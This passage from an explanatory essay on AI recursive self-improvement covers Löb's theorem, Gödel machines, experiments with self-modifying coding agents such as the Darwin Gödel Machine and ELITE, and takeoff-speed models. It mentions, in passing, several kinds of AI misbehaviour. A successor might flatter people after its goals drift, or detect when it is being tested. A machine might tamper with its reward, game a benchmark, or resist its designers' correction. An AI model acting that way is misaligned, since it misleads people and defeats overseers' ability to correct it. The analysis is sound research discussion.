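4. Now suppose that T can prove □φ → φ. With step 3, it can then prove □L → φ.
5. But □L → φ is equivalent to L, so T has proved L. It can therefore also prove □L.
6. From □L and □L → φ, T can prove φ.

If φ is a falsehood such as 0 = 1, then □φ → φ means that T never proves 0 = 1. A system that could prove this about itself could therefore prove 0 = 1.

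Let φ be the statement that some action is safe. The AI knows that the successor will take the action only if □φ holds, so it must prove □φ → φ to conclude that the action is safe. By Löb's theorem, it can prove □φ → φ only for actions it can already prove safe. It would therefore have to do the successor's thinking in advance, which the Vingean principle rules out. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle.

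The obstacle arises when an AI must trust proofs that don't exist yet. If the successor presented each proof before acting, the AI could check them one at a time. An AI can also prove directly that X+1 returns every matching memory, without trusting future proofs. But a Gödel machine that rewrites its proof searcher has to judge the value of rewrites that the new searcher will make later. Schmidhuber answered that any proof of the required inequality covers those later changes, which is true if the machine has such a proof. The most natural way to get one is to argue that the later rewrites will be good because the machine will have proved them good. Löb's theorem can block that argument, and Schmidhuber doesn't discuss the theorem.

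### Ways around the obstacle

An AI could use a stronger system than its successor does. If the AI's system consists of T plus the assumption that everything T proves is true, the AI can trust a successor that uses T. But each successor must then be weaker than the one before. If an AI starts 100 levels above T, its successors reach T after at most 100 generations. Starting at an infinite level doesn't help, because any descending sequence of these levels ends after finitely many steps.

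The weaker systems also lose real mathematical ability. In the hydra game, the player cuts off one head at a time and the hydra grows new ones, yet the player always wins eventually. Peano arithmetic, a standard system for reasoning about whole numbers, can prove this for hydras of any particular height, but not for all heights. A system that also assumes the truth of whatever Peano arithmetic proves can prove it for all heights.

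Another idea was to change the rule so that an action is approved if it is safe or if the AI can prove that it is approved. This rule approves every action, however harmful, even though it looks like a cautious way to let the AI rely on its own reasoning. By definition, □(approved) → approved holds for any action, so by Löb's theorem the AI can prove that the action is approved. A mistake in a rule like this could be much worse than a bug in a memory algorithm.

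Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did find two technical solutions. One uses an infinite series of systems, T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, in which Tₙ trusts Tₙ₊₁ on the condition that the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in set theory. Each system can check this for any particular n, so the AI can always trust its immediate successor. Without the condition, T₀ could translate all its proofs into T₁, conclude that its own proofs are sound, and so become inconsistent. With the condition, T₀ is consistent, but it proves that set theory contains a contradiction. An AI built this way would hold an odd false belief about mathematics (assuming, as mathematicians do, that set theory is consistent).

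The other solution gives the system a number k but not its value. As long as k is above zero, the system may trust a proof, but the conclusion holds only with k reduced by one. Each generation therefore lowers k by one. The designers can show that k could be as large as anyone likes, so the series can have any number of generations. But it isn't clear what k would correspond to in a real AI's beliefs.

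Trusting successors too easily causes a different failure. Suppose an AI has to press a button once, at any time it likes. If it can prove that its successor will make sure the button gets pressed, it can leave the job to the successor, which can do the same. Every AI in an endless series then has a proof that the button will get pressed, but none presses it. A deadline prevents this, and so does a large enough penalty for each delay.

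Fallenstein and Soares reviewed this research because they considered it the best available formal model of abstract reasoning. In the abstract MIRI published, they also wrote that real agents were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. This concession weakens the strongest reading of the 2008 reply. An AI could still reason well about its changes without proving them, but then some of those changes will fail.

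### Why proof matters more for goals than for speed

Some researchers have doubted that the Löbian obstacle will matter much in practice, because people predict their own future choices fairly well without proving anything. But people don't repeatedly rewrite their own brains. If an AI makes 1,000 changes to itself, each with an independent chance of damaging its goals, that chance must be about one in 10,000 for the goals to have a 90% chance of surviving. With a billion changes, it must be about one in ten billion.

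Damage to goals is worse than most other faults because an AI uses its goals to judge later changes. If X+1 turns out to be slow, the AI will notice and go back to X. But if an AI designed to give people accurate answers makes a change that leaves it valuing their approval slightly more than accuracy, it will prefer successors that flatter people, and each successor may take this further. The AI's later tests won't show a fault, because they will be based on the changed goals.

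AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have a stronger reason to want proofs than someone who only wants a faster program. Tests can only sample an AI's behaviour. If a successor misbehaves in one situation in 100,000, a test of 10,000 random situations will miss the fault about 90% of the time. A successor that can tell when it is being tested might pass every test. A proof would cover every situation its assumptions describe.

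The Gödel machine has some protection against adopting a bogus utility function that promises enormous rewards. It can change its utility function only if it proves that the change is better according to the present one. Schmidhuber gave this answer to people who worried about that risk.

The original utility function may still be a bad one. Schmidhuber noted that if repeating one simple action forever earns the most reward, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. It might also prove that it could get more reward by interfering with whatever delivers the reward than by doing its job, much as EURISKO's heuristic H59 inflated its own score. A machine that preserves its goals will also preserve any mistake its designers made in them, and may resist their attempts to correct it.

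### What a proof leaves out

A proof about a program depends on a specification, which states exactly what the program should do, and on a model of the hardware and surroundings. If either is wrong, the program can fail even though the proof is valid. Schmidhuber acknowledged that all physical hardware makes errors, and suggested that a realistic Gödel machine would prove only that statements are true with some probability.

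The lack of a specification is harder to overcome. Even an AI that avoided the limit set by Rice's theorem, by writing programs that are easy to analyse, would have to state what it wanted to prove, and the most useful improvements are the hardest to state:

| Change | What the AI might prove | What it would still not know |
|---|---|---|
| A faster version of X | It returns the same memories in fewer steps | Whether the saving is worth much |
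| A new algorithm, X+1 | It returns every memory that matches the cue | Whether the planner makes better plans |
| A wider layer in a network | The network behaves as before | Whether training will make use of it |
| A network retrained on new data | Very little | Whether its abilities and goals are still intact |

Proof works best in the first row, where the old program is the specification for the new one. Hal Finney's doubt about whether faster code makes an AI smarter applies to exactly these changes. For the last row, nobody can define "intact" in terms of the weights.

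### Proofs of narrower properties

Proof could still prevent particular kinds of damage. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin (2026) argues that self-modifying programs should have to supply a proof with every change. A person, a language model or a search program proposes the change and writes the proof. A small, trusted checker rejects any change whose proof is invalid, so the proposer doesn't have to be reliable. Amin thinks this is becoming practical because proof checkers have improved and language models can now write some of the proofs.

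She demonstrates the method on an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. A program running on it can change the interpreter's rules. In its language, (+ 1 2) means 1 + 2. One proposed change makes a number at the start of an expression mean multiplication, so that (2 3 4) gives 24. The checker accepts this change because it comes with a proof that it only adds to what the interpreter could do before, so (+ 1 2) still gives 3. Another proposed change would double every numerical result. The checker rejects it because no such proof exists.

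The rules for accepting changes can also change, but only if a checker one level up approves, a protection that EURISKO's safeguards lacked.

This method avoids much of the difficulty with Löb's theorem because the checker examines each proof when it arrives, so nobody has to trust a successor's future proofs in advance. But the rule in the demonstration would reject an X+1 that gave better answers to old requests, because the answers would be different. Amin allows other rules, such as meeting a written specification, but somebody would have to write that specification. She leaves open which kinds of system and checker can work together.

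Proof could therefore reduce the number of dead AIs in the 2008 objection, but an AI that required it would also reject most of the changes that might make it more intelligent. The researchers who built the Darwin Gödel Machine dropped the requirement because they judged it impossible in practice to prove that most changes are beneficial. They had their agent test its changes instead. Schmidhuber has since worked on agents of this kind too. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, which he co-wrote with Wang, Piękos and colleagues, approximates his original machine with coding agents that edit their own code.

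## Experiments with AI agents that rewrite their own code

Most people in the 2008 thread agreed that an AI that chose its changes well would do better than one that changed itself at random, but they had no way to measure how well an AI could choose. Language models can now read and write ordinary code, and researchers have built agents that modify their own scaffolds and measured the results.

### Fixing several bugs in one step

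The first useful measurement came from a test of edits, before anyone applied them to an agent's own code. In *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) put up to five bugs in a short function that adds four binary digits and reports whether the total is odd. The first four bugs each gave one variable a wrong name, and the fifth made the function divide by three instead of two. The researchers compared two ways of changing the function, each of which had to fix all the bugs in a single step.

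One was random mutation, which replaces elements of a program with others. To make the task as easy as possible for random mutation, the researchers allowed only replacements, since a replacement could undo any of the bugs, and tuned the mutation rate by hand. The other was a small language model with 300 million weights. Its developers had trained it on changes that programmers made to files on the code-sharing site GitHub, to predict each change from the old file and the programmer's short description. In this test the description was "Fixed bugs."

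Random mutation became exponentially less likely to succeed with each extra bug. It never fixed all five in 100,000 attempts, which suggests a true success rate below about one in 33,000. The language model fixed all five. Its success rate fell only with the fifth bug, which was a different kind of mistake.

These measurements on real code illustrate the earlier arithmetic about changes that work only in combination. Under random mutation, each correction has to arise by a separate accident. The model seems to have treated the four wrong names as one mistake, so it was almost as likely to correct all four as to correct one.

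The test favoured the model. The function came with a comment that explained what it should do, which random mutation couldn't use. Checking whether a sum is odd is also a standard exercise, so the model had probably seen many correct versions. But the result was similar for a quadratic formula with its plus signs changed to minus signs, where the comment revealed less.

In their main experiment, Lehman and colleagues used the model to generate mutations in an evolutionary search for programs that design walking robots. The search produced hundreds of thousands of working programs, although the model's training data included nothing of the kind. Its instructions were vague, such as "Small change to make_walker function", and didn't include a request for a better robot. The mutations were therefore only partly blind, because the model made changes that a programmer might plausibly make, but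 without being directed to improve the robot. Selection then favored the programs whose robots walked well.

The search improved robots but changed little of its own system, although the researchers did retrain the model on the search's successes. Zhou and colleagues also distinguish between improving a product and improving the system itself when they discuss later systems such as AlphaEvolve, which searches for better algorithms. They count a system as evolving itself only if it changes a part of itself that it then reuses.

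### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, turned this kind of edit on the agent's own code. Their system starts with one deliberately simple agent. It consists of a language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing files or replacing them whole. The system then repeats five steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents that score well and have few offspring, but gives every agent some chance.
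2. The parent reads the records of its own attempts at programming tasks and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent writes that feature into a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the copy on 10 tasks and, if it can still edit code, on 50 more. In one of the two experiments, the best copies also get a further 140.
5. The system adds the copy to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if its score is poor. It discards the rest.

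The system is a clear case of evaluate-and-select because its second step proposes educated guesses and its fourth sorts them by testing.

The researchers used two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). In SWE-bench Verified, the agent has to fix real reported problems in open-source projects by changing their code. Polyglot contains programming exercises in several languages. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

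A human programmer might have made the same improvements. The agent learned to view selected lines of a file and to replace specific text without rewriting the text around it. It also began to make several attempts at a task and have a language model choose the best.

Two comparison runs tested which parts of the system mattered. In one, the original agent made every modification, even after it had produced improved agents. Scores rose early, but the gains soon tapered off. In the other, the researchers removed the archive and always built on the latest working agent. A single bad change then made further progress harder. The full system outscored both runs on both benchmarks.

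The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive makes up for its lack of foresight. The lineage of its best SWE-bench agent includes two agents that scored worse than their parents. A system that kept only improvements would have dropped them, just as a search that rejected every harmful mutation would have missed some routes to EQU in Avida. An AI that really understood its design could have made those two changes because it saw where they led, but the Darwin Gödel Machine made them without that foresight and could build on them only because the archive kept the weaker agents.

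Still, it needed only 80 proposals to get this far, vastly fewer than random edits would have needed. Testing took most of the time and money. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost a considerable amount in language model fees.

The system couldn't rewrite its rules for keeping the archive and picking parents, or the weights of the language model. *Hyperagents* (2026) points out that the procedure that writes the instructions for each modification was also fixed and was designed for programming benchmarks, which restricts how far the system can improve itself at other work.

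### What a test score measures

These experiments depend on the assumption that an agent that does better on programming tasks is also better at modifying itself, which is plausible because self-modification is a programming task. But an agent can raise its score without becoming a better programmer, through a trick like that of EURISKO's heuristic H59. Zhang and colleagues saw no harmful behaviour in their agents, which they ran in isolated environments. But they warned that if a benchmark leaves out something people care about, such as security, repeated self-modification could make the problem worse with every generation.

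Selection can also inflate scores when no agent does anything of the kind. Suppose 80 equally good agents take the same 60 tasks, and each has a 50% chance of solving each task. The best of them will score about 66% by luck alone. Real agents' scores vary less than this because some tasks are easy for all of them and others impossible, but selection still inflates the best score.

The Polyglot results contain a likely example. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks that the system used during its search, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The first agent scored 14.0% and 14.2%, so the gain was nearly a third smaller on the full benchmark.

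The remaining two thirds look genuine. With a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent that had evolved on SWE-bench solved 59.5% of the tasks, while the original agent solved 19.0% with the same model. The same evolved agent also did better than the original on Polyglot, scoring 28.9%, although its evolution had included no Polyglot tasks. The benefit was smaller in the other direction, with the agent that had evolved on Polyglot scoring 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the original.

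Zhou and colleagues recommend this sort of check for all such systems. They would compare the changed agent with the unchanged one on tasks that played no part in the changes. If researchers use related tasks to build an agent, select it and report its performance, they can mistake its growing fit to the evaluator for general progress.

### Getting more out of each test

Several later systems keep the archive and the tests but use the results better.

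The Huxley-Gödel Machine changes how the system picks parents. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that an agent that does well on a benchmark may be poor at producing better agents. The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore scores each agent by the pooled results of the agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A has solved 8 of 10 tasks and its descendants 40 of 100, while agent B has solved 6 of 10 and its descendants 70 of 100. The Darwin Gödel Machine would favor A, which has the higher score of its own. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would favor B, because B and its descendants have solved 76 of 110 tasks, while A and its descendants have solved 48 of 110.

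The Huxley-Gödel Machine runs tests one at a time, mostly on agents that look promising, so it can try more agents with the same number of tests. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, ran it and the Darwin Gödel Machine from the same starting agent, with about 800 task attempts each. By their figures, the Darwin Gödel Machine made about 25 self-modifications and the Huxley-Gödel Machine made about 59. The Huxley-Gödel Machine also finished in 15.7 hours, compared with 43.2, and scored slightly higher, 88.3% against 86.7%.

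*Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents learn from each other. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a useful discovery in one line of descent never reaches another. Group-Evolving Agents picks two parents at a time and gives both the combined record of their code changes, failed tasks and test results. It prefers parents that score well and that solve different tasks from their nearest rivals in the archive. Its best agent reached 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 88.3% on Polyglot, compared with 56.7% and 68.3% for a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that produced a similar number of agents.

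The starting scores were 20.0% and 38.2%, but the rise from there overstates the effect of the scaffold changes because Weng and colleagues switched to a stronger language model partway through each run. The comparison with the Darwin Gödel Machine is fairer because both systems' runs included the switch.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines the evidence an agent has when it decides what to change. Earlier systems generally showed the agent one failed attempt at one task. The Mendel Gödel Machine can also show it two of its own attempts at different tasks, or an attempt at the same task by an agent from another branch.

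A simplified version of their mathematical model shows why this should help. Suppose a task depends on eight parts of the agent and one of them is faulty. An agent that knows only that it failed picks the right part one time in eight. Now suppose the same fault makes it fail a second task, and the two tasks have only two parts in common. The fault must be in one of those two, so the agent picks the right one half the time. In the terms used earlier for insight, the comparison saves two bits, and it requires no further runs because the archive already holds both attempts. The saving depends on the two failures having the same cause, which an agent may have no way of knowing.

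With this method, a fairly small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, went from 50.8% to 93.3% on Polyglot. Its weights didn't change.

These systems replace some trial and error with diagnosis, but they all still have to run agents on tasks and count the successes to choose which ones to build on.

### Choosing changes without test scores

The closest test of Yudkowsky's 2008 claim is ELITE (Explore-then-Integrate), a system that Ren, Schmidhuber and colleagues proposed. It chooses changes by reading code and is never given a modified agent's benchmark score.

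Each generation starts from one parent and has five steps:

1. A language model reads the parent's source code and a short history of earlier changes. It proposes seven improvements. For each it has to name a specific limitation in the present code, a mechanism that would remove it, and the conditions that a finished version must meet.
2. The agent implements each proposal separately, in its own copy of the parent.
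3. A script checks each copy. It confirms, for example, that the program compiles, that its tools load and that the agent changed only files it had permission to change.
4. The agent reads summaries of the copies that passed, picks one to three of them and studies their code in full. It then goes back to the parent and writes a single new version that combines the mechanisms it wants to keep.
5. A stricter script checks the new version, this time by running parts of it in a few prepared situations. If the new version passes, it becomes the next parent. Otherwise the old parent stays.

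ELITE differs most from evolution in its fourth step, where it can take a mechanism out of one copy, correct it and fit it to a mechanism from another. Natural selection can only keep or lose a whole organism. The Darwin Gödel Machine likewise keeps whole agents, even if a good feature and a bad one arrive together.

In one case, the parent's tool for running commands had two faults. It never reported whether a command had failed, and it got stuck if a command printed a lot of text. One copy made the tool report the exit code, a number that shows whether a command succeeded or failed. Another copy changed how the tool reads a command's output. The researchers later tried all the versions on a command that prints 100,000 lines and then fails with code 7. The parent and the first copy got stuck. The second copy returned every line but no exit code. The version that combined both changes returned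 every line and the code.

In another case, the agent found and removed a fault in a proposal. One copy had a new method for editing files, which looked for the closest match if it couldn't find the exact text to replace. When asked to replace a setting called "timeout_s" in a file that didn't contain it, the copy replaced "timeout_ms" instead. The combined version refused this edit because it accepted a near match only if the difference was in the spaces at the end of a line.

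These are modest pieces of programming, but they fit the definition of insight quite well. Before anyone had scored the result, the agent worked out what a piece of code was for and anticipated what would go wrong with it.

### How well it worked

Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the two evaluate-and-select systems on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, another collection of problems from real software projects. They ran each system three times from the same starting agent, using the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They then tested the final agents on 50 tasks each from SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot, which none of the systems had used.

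| | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Task attempts during the search | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | | | |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 810 | 43.2 | $45 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 800 | 15.7 | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 0 | 4.9 | $8 |

The three systems scored about the same on SWE-bench Pro. One task out of 60 equals 1.7 percentage points, so ELITE trails the Darwin Gödel Machine by less than one task and the Huxley-Gödel Machine by less than two. Scores from repeated runs of the same system varied by about as much.

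This near tie is better for ELITE than it appears, because the other two systems chose their agents by their results on these same 60 tasks. On each of the two benchmarks that were new to all three systems, ELITE's worst run beat the best run of either rival.

The two rivals gained more than 26 points on SWE-bench Pro and almost nothing elsewhere, which suggests they had largely adapted to the 60 tasks. The results were more mixed when the researchers repeated the experiment with a different language model, Qwen-3.7-Plus. Both rivals gained 6 points on SWE-bench Verified, and one gained 8 on Polyglot. ELITE still transferred best, but it fell further behind on SWE-bench Pro, scoring 45.6% against the rivals' 50.0% and 48.3%. That experiment included only one run of each rival.

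ELITE was 8.8 times as fast as the Darwin Gödel Machine and 3.2 times as fast as the Huxley-Gödel Machine. The researchers note that these ratios are affected by the different numbers of processes the systems ran at once. Cost and the number of task attempts are sounder comparisons. Skipping the tests also let ELITE attempt about 80 self-modifications, more than either of the other systems, in less than a third of the time.

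The starting agent was crude and had obvious faults, so the researchers also tried ELITE on mini-swe-agent, an established scaffold that people had designed and refined. They used a much stronger language model, Claude Opus 5.5. Ten generations produced six accepted versions and raised the agent's score on the 60 tasks from 71.7% to 83.3%. Its score also rose from 70.0% to 78.0% on SWE-bench Verified and from 72.0% to 78.0% on Polyglot.

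### How much testing it still needed

ELITE doesn't use test scores, but it does run checks. Ren and colleagues removed or replaced one part of the system at a time to see what each contributed. They ran the full system and the version without checks three times each, and the other versions once each.

| Version | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |
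| Keep the copy with the best score on 30 Pro tasks | 91.7% | 70.0% | 62.0% |
| Keep the copy that the language model prefers | 83.3% | 68.0% | 64.0% |
| Make one change per generation and keep it | 81.7% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Implement all seven proposals together | 78.3% | 72.0% | 66.0% |
| No checks | 59.4% | 51.3% | 45.3% |
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |

Without the checks, ten generations of reasoned changes lowered ELITE's average over the three benchmarks from the starting agent's 62.7% to 52.0%. This is probably because ELITE has no archive. If it accepts a version with a fault in an essential function, every later version descends from that one, and the faulty agent has to write the repairs.

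These simple checks test whether a program runs and follows the rules for using its tools, but not whether it has become a better programmer. A human programmer would hardly count them as testing an idea. But they catch the slips that people and language models make even when the idea is sound, and the system evidently couldn't do without them.

The full-testing version that tried every copy on 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks and kept the best one had the highest Pro score of all, 91.7%. It needed 210 task attempts per generation and scored lower than ELITE on the other two benchmarks, but someone who wants an agent for one known kind of work might still prefer it.

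The version that made one change at a time did no combining and used no scores, yet it recovered most of the gain on SWE-bench Pro. Most of the improvement there seems to come from the language model's ability to spot faults in a program. Comparing seven copies helped mainly on the other benchmarks, where single changes produced no gain. Each version was run only once, with 50 or 60 tasks per benchmark, so we can be fairly confident only in the larger differences in the table.

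### How many of the changes failed

In one closely examined ELITE run, the system produced 48 modified copies, and 41 passed the first check. The commenter in 2008 had predicted the opposite, with more dead AIs than live ones. An overly strict script wrongly rejected six of the other seven copies, and the last had changed a file it wasn't allowed to touch.

A copy can pass the check without being an improvement, so the researchers later ran some of the copies on the 60 tasks. In the first generation that led to an accepted change, six of the seven copies scored between 76.7% and 83.3%, above their parent's 60.0%. The seventh scored 3.3%, so it was effectively broken. By comparison, a single random edit broke nearly two thirds of the copies in the study by Schulte and colleagues.

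The high success rate of six in seven comes from the first step, when the faults were easy to see. The combined version from that step scored 81.7%. The system then accepted four more updates, two of which lowered the score. The final agent scored 86.7%, solving only three more tasks than the combined version. Once the obvious faults were gone, reading the code was a much less reliable guide to what would help.

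Five of the ten generations produced no accepted change. In three, the system failed to put together a usable set of proposals, and in two, the combined version failed the second check. ELITE kept the old parent each time, so the failures did not harm the working agent.

### What kind of insight this is

In all the self-modifying systems described here, only the scaffold changed, not the language model's weights. The agents read ordinary Python code, which a human programmer could have read just as well. ELITE therefore supports Yudkowsky's claim for the scaffold, the part of an AI that resembles the software he and the commenter had in mind, but it doesn't show that a language model can find faults in its own weights.

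The insight also came largely from people. A language model can recognise that a tool should report an exit code because it has learned from a great deal of code by programmers who knew this. People also wrote ELITE's instructions for proposing and combining changes, which include design advice, such as not adding several complete passes through the same task. ELITE isn't allowed to alter the procedure that runs its evolution. It is still unclear how well it would do at a kind of change that no programmer has made before.

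The tests were also narrow. The 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks come from 11 projects, and the 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks come from only two. Repeating a run shows how much the result varies on those tasks, but not how well the agent would do on others.

Within these limits, the present systems combine insight with testing. Their proposals succeed far more often than random changes would, and the best systems can go through ten generations without a test score. But a language model can give different answers to the same question, some of them wrong, so its reasoning is not the "deterministic abstract reasoning" of Yudkowsky's reply. In ELITE, only the scripts that check the result are deterministic.

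## Whether better parts make the whole improve faster

ELITE's gains shrank after it fixed the obvious faults, which fits the fifth premise of the 2008 comment. If the easy improvements always come first, takeoff could be slow even if every new part works.

Yudkowsky agreed that some systems would run out of improvements, but he thought others would speed up. He compared self-improvement to owning bonds. An owner who spends the interest earns the same amount every year, while one who buys more bonds with it earns more each year, in proportion to the bonds already held. An AI that improves its own algorithms resembles the second owner, because each improvement helps it search for the next.

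Feedback of this kind can still stop producing gains. Yudkowsky's example was an optimising compiler that compiles its own source code. It gets faster once, perhaps by 50%, but compiling the same source code again only produces the same program sooner. His other example, EURISKO, also stopped improving. He concluded that recursion "should either flatline or blow up". A slow, steady takeoff would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns, which he compared to flying through a very narrow keyhole.

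### How narrow the keyhole is

In a simple model, this claim depends on an exponent φ, which measures how strongly an AI's present ability speeds up further progress. If the AI's ability A grows at a rate proportional to A^φ, each doubling of A takes 2^(1−φ) times as long as the one before.

| φ | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|
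| 0.5 | 41% longer | 75 years |
| 0.9 | 7% longer | 14 years |
| 1 | The same | 10 years |
| 1.1 | 7% shorter | 7.5 years |
| 1.5 | 29% shorter | 3.3 years |

Yudkowsky is right about this model over a long enough period, because only a φ of exactly 1 gives steady growth. If φ is below 1, percentage growth fades towards zero, and if φ is above 1, ability becomes infinite in a finite time. But φ doesn't have to be very close to 1 for growth to be fairly steady over ten doublings, which make an AI about 1,000 times as able. Any φ from 0.9 to 1.1 gets it there in roughly 7 to 14 years.

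The commenter's conclusion has a similar weakness. If the first doubling takes a day instead of a year, an AI with a φ of 0.5 completes ten doublings in 75 days, despite steeply diminishing returns. So the speed of a takeoff depends on both how long the first improvements take and how quickly later ones get harder. Yudkowsky himself doubted that equations like these could describe a self-improving AI.

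### Objections in the thread

Phil Goetz, another commenter, called "flatline or blow up" the most important and controversial claim in the post. He argued that knowledge compounds only when it spreads into new fields. People who keep working on one problem, such as making faster chips, need exponentially more resources to keep making the same progress. An AI that keeps studying how to improve itself is also working on one problem, so if each step takes ten times as much effort as the last, the AI has to become ten times as productive with every step to keep its pace.

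Another commenter replied that chips could be an example of increasing returns, because the number of components on a chip had doubled faster than the money spent on making them. But returns diminished when measured by how many moves ahead a chess program could look. Whether returns diminish therefore depends partly on what one measures, and the commenters in the thread had no agreed measure of an AI's ability.

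Yudkowsky asked what could plausibly slow self-improvement other than diminishing returns. He thought the evolution of the brain nearly ruled out diminishing returns up to the human level. He gave the example of bureaucracy, which slows economic growth, but he didn't expect it to slow an AI. He also asked why an AI wouldn't remove whatever was slowing it down. When someone pointed out that mathematics sets limits, such as how much information a channel can carry without error, he agreed, but replied that limits far above the human level would still leave room for what he meant by FOOM.

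Goetz said he could accept a claim that FOOM was probable, but that anyone who called it almost inevitable should work out the equations "with specific numbers", which nobody did.

### Amdahl's law

One brake that the thread overlooked is simple arithmetic. The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that a faster part speeds up a whole job only to the extent that the job uses it. Suppose a job takes one hour, and a step that takes up a fraction f of the hour becomes s times as fast. The step now takes f/s of an hour and everything else still takes 1 − f, so

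speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

| Share of the time the step takes | Whole job if the step becomes 52 times as fast | Limit if the step takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 times as fast | 1.05 |
| 50% | 1.96 times as fast | 2 |
| 90% | 8.5 times as fast | 10 |
| 99% | 34 times as fast | 100 |

If an AI replaces only its memory module, the other modules take as long as they did before. If retrieval takes half of the AI's working time, no new memory module can make the AI twice as fast just by retrieving more quickly.

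X+1 could do more if it also improved the results. A planner that gets more relevant memories may need fewer steps, which shortens the other half of the work as well. Amdahl's law still holds in that case, but the upgrade has sped up more than one part.

Google's AlphaEvolve is a good example of the law. It is an agent that uses Google's Gemini language models to write programs, then selects among them with automatic tests. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication, one of the basic operations in training Gemini. This made that piece of code 23% faster and reduced Gemini's training time by 1%.

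Those two numbers, both reported by Google, imply that the code had taken up about 4% or 5% of the training time, depending on how Google measured the 23%. Even if AlphaEvolve had reduced the code's running time to zero, training would have been only about 5% shorter. An agent built on Gemini made Gemini quicker to train, which is literally recursive self-improvement, but it would take 69 successive reductions of 1% to halve the training time.

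### Large gains on one task and smaller gains overall

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a test the company runs on each new model. The model is given code that trains a small AI and asked to make it run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

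Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold figure as a speed-up of real training, because it depends heavily on how much room for improvement the original code left. The comparison between models is more useful, and shows a big advance in less than a year. But even if this kind of work had taken up half of Anthropic's research time, a 52-fold speed-up would have slightly less than doubled the overall pace of research.

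Anthropic's other figures are closer to its actual work. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer there added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adopted in May. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they could produce about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thinks the eightfold and fourfold figures both overstate the productivity gain.

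Amdahl's law gives a rough check on these numbers. If AI made some of the staff's work eight times as fast and left the rest unchanged, they would produce four times as much overall only if the faster work had previously taken up 86% of their time. That share seems high for people who also have to choose experiments, wait for results and review code. Anthropic reports that review has already become a bottleneck because people can't read code as quickly as Claude writes it.

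The assessment that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 is more modest. Anthropic concluded that the model was not close to replacing its researchers and engineers and did not cross the company's threshold for a dramatic acceleration due to AI. Staff can produce a few times as much while the company develops AI only somewhat faster, because much of that development consists of running computers. All these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the models and decides what counts as crossing its threshold.

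### How strong the feedback is

A group of economists has since tried to supply the equations that Goetz asked for. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, follow the feedback around a loop with three links:

- A more capable AI adds to the total research effort.
- More research effort produces more efficient algorithms, which need less computing to reach a given level of ability.
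- More efficient algorithms produce a more capable AI.

The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1%. Multiplying the three elasticities gives the strength of the loop. If the product is above 1, progress keeps accelerating without any extra people or computers. If it is below 1, progress slows down unless people keep adding both. If it is exactly 1, which is Yudkowsky's keyhole, growth continues at a steady percentage.

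To quantify the links in the loop, the economists measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. They estimated that algorithms have to become about 15% more efficient to raise a model's score by one point. They used an elasticity of 1 for the link from research effort to algorithmic efficiency, because both seem to have roughly tripled each year. The loop can therefore keep accelerating only if one extra point makes research at least 15% more productive.

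They found almost no direct evidence about that last quantity, so they made a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped with engineering work. If AI now makes Anthropic's staff four times as productive, as staff reported in a survey, each point added about 9% to their productivity. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold increase.

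The fourfold figure is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues also note that it concerns people's own tasks, which are only one part of research. A separate survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even a doubling over the 16 points would be a gain of only about 4% per point.

But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the benefit of each point has probably been rising. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent figure would be 19%, which is above the threshold. The threshold is just as uncertain. The paper also lists an estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year instead of three times. With that estimate and the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls to about 7%, so 9% is enough.

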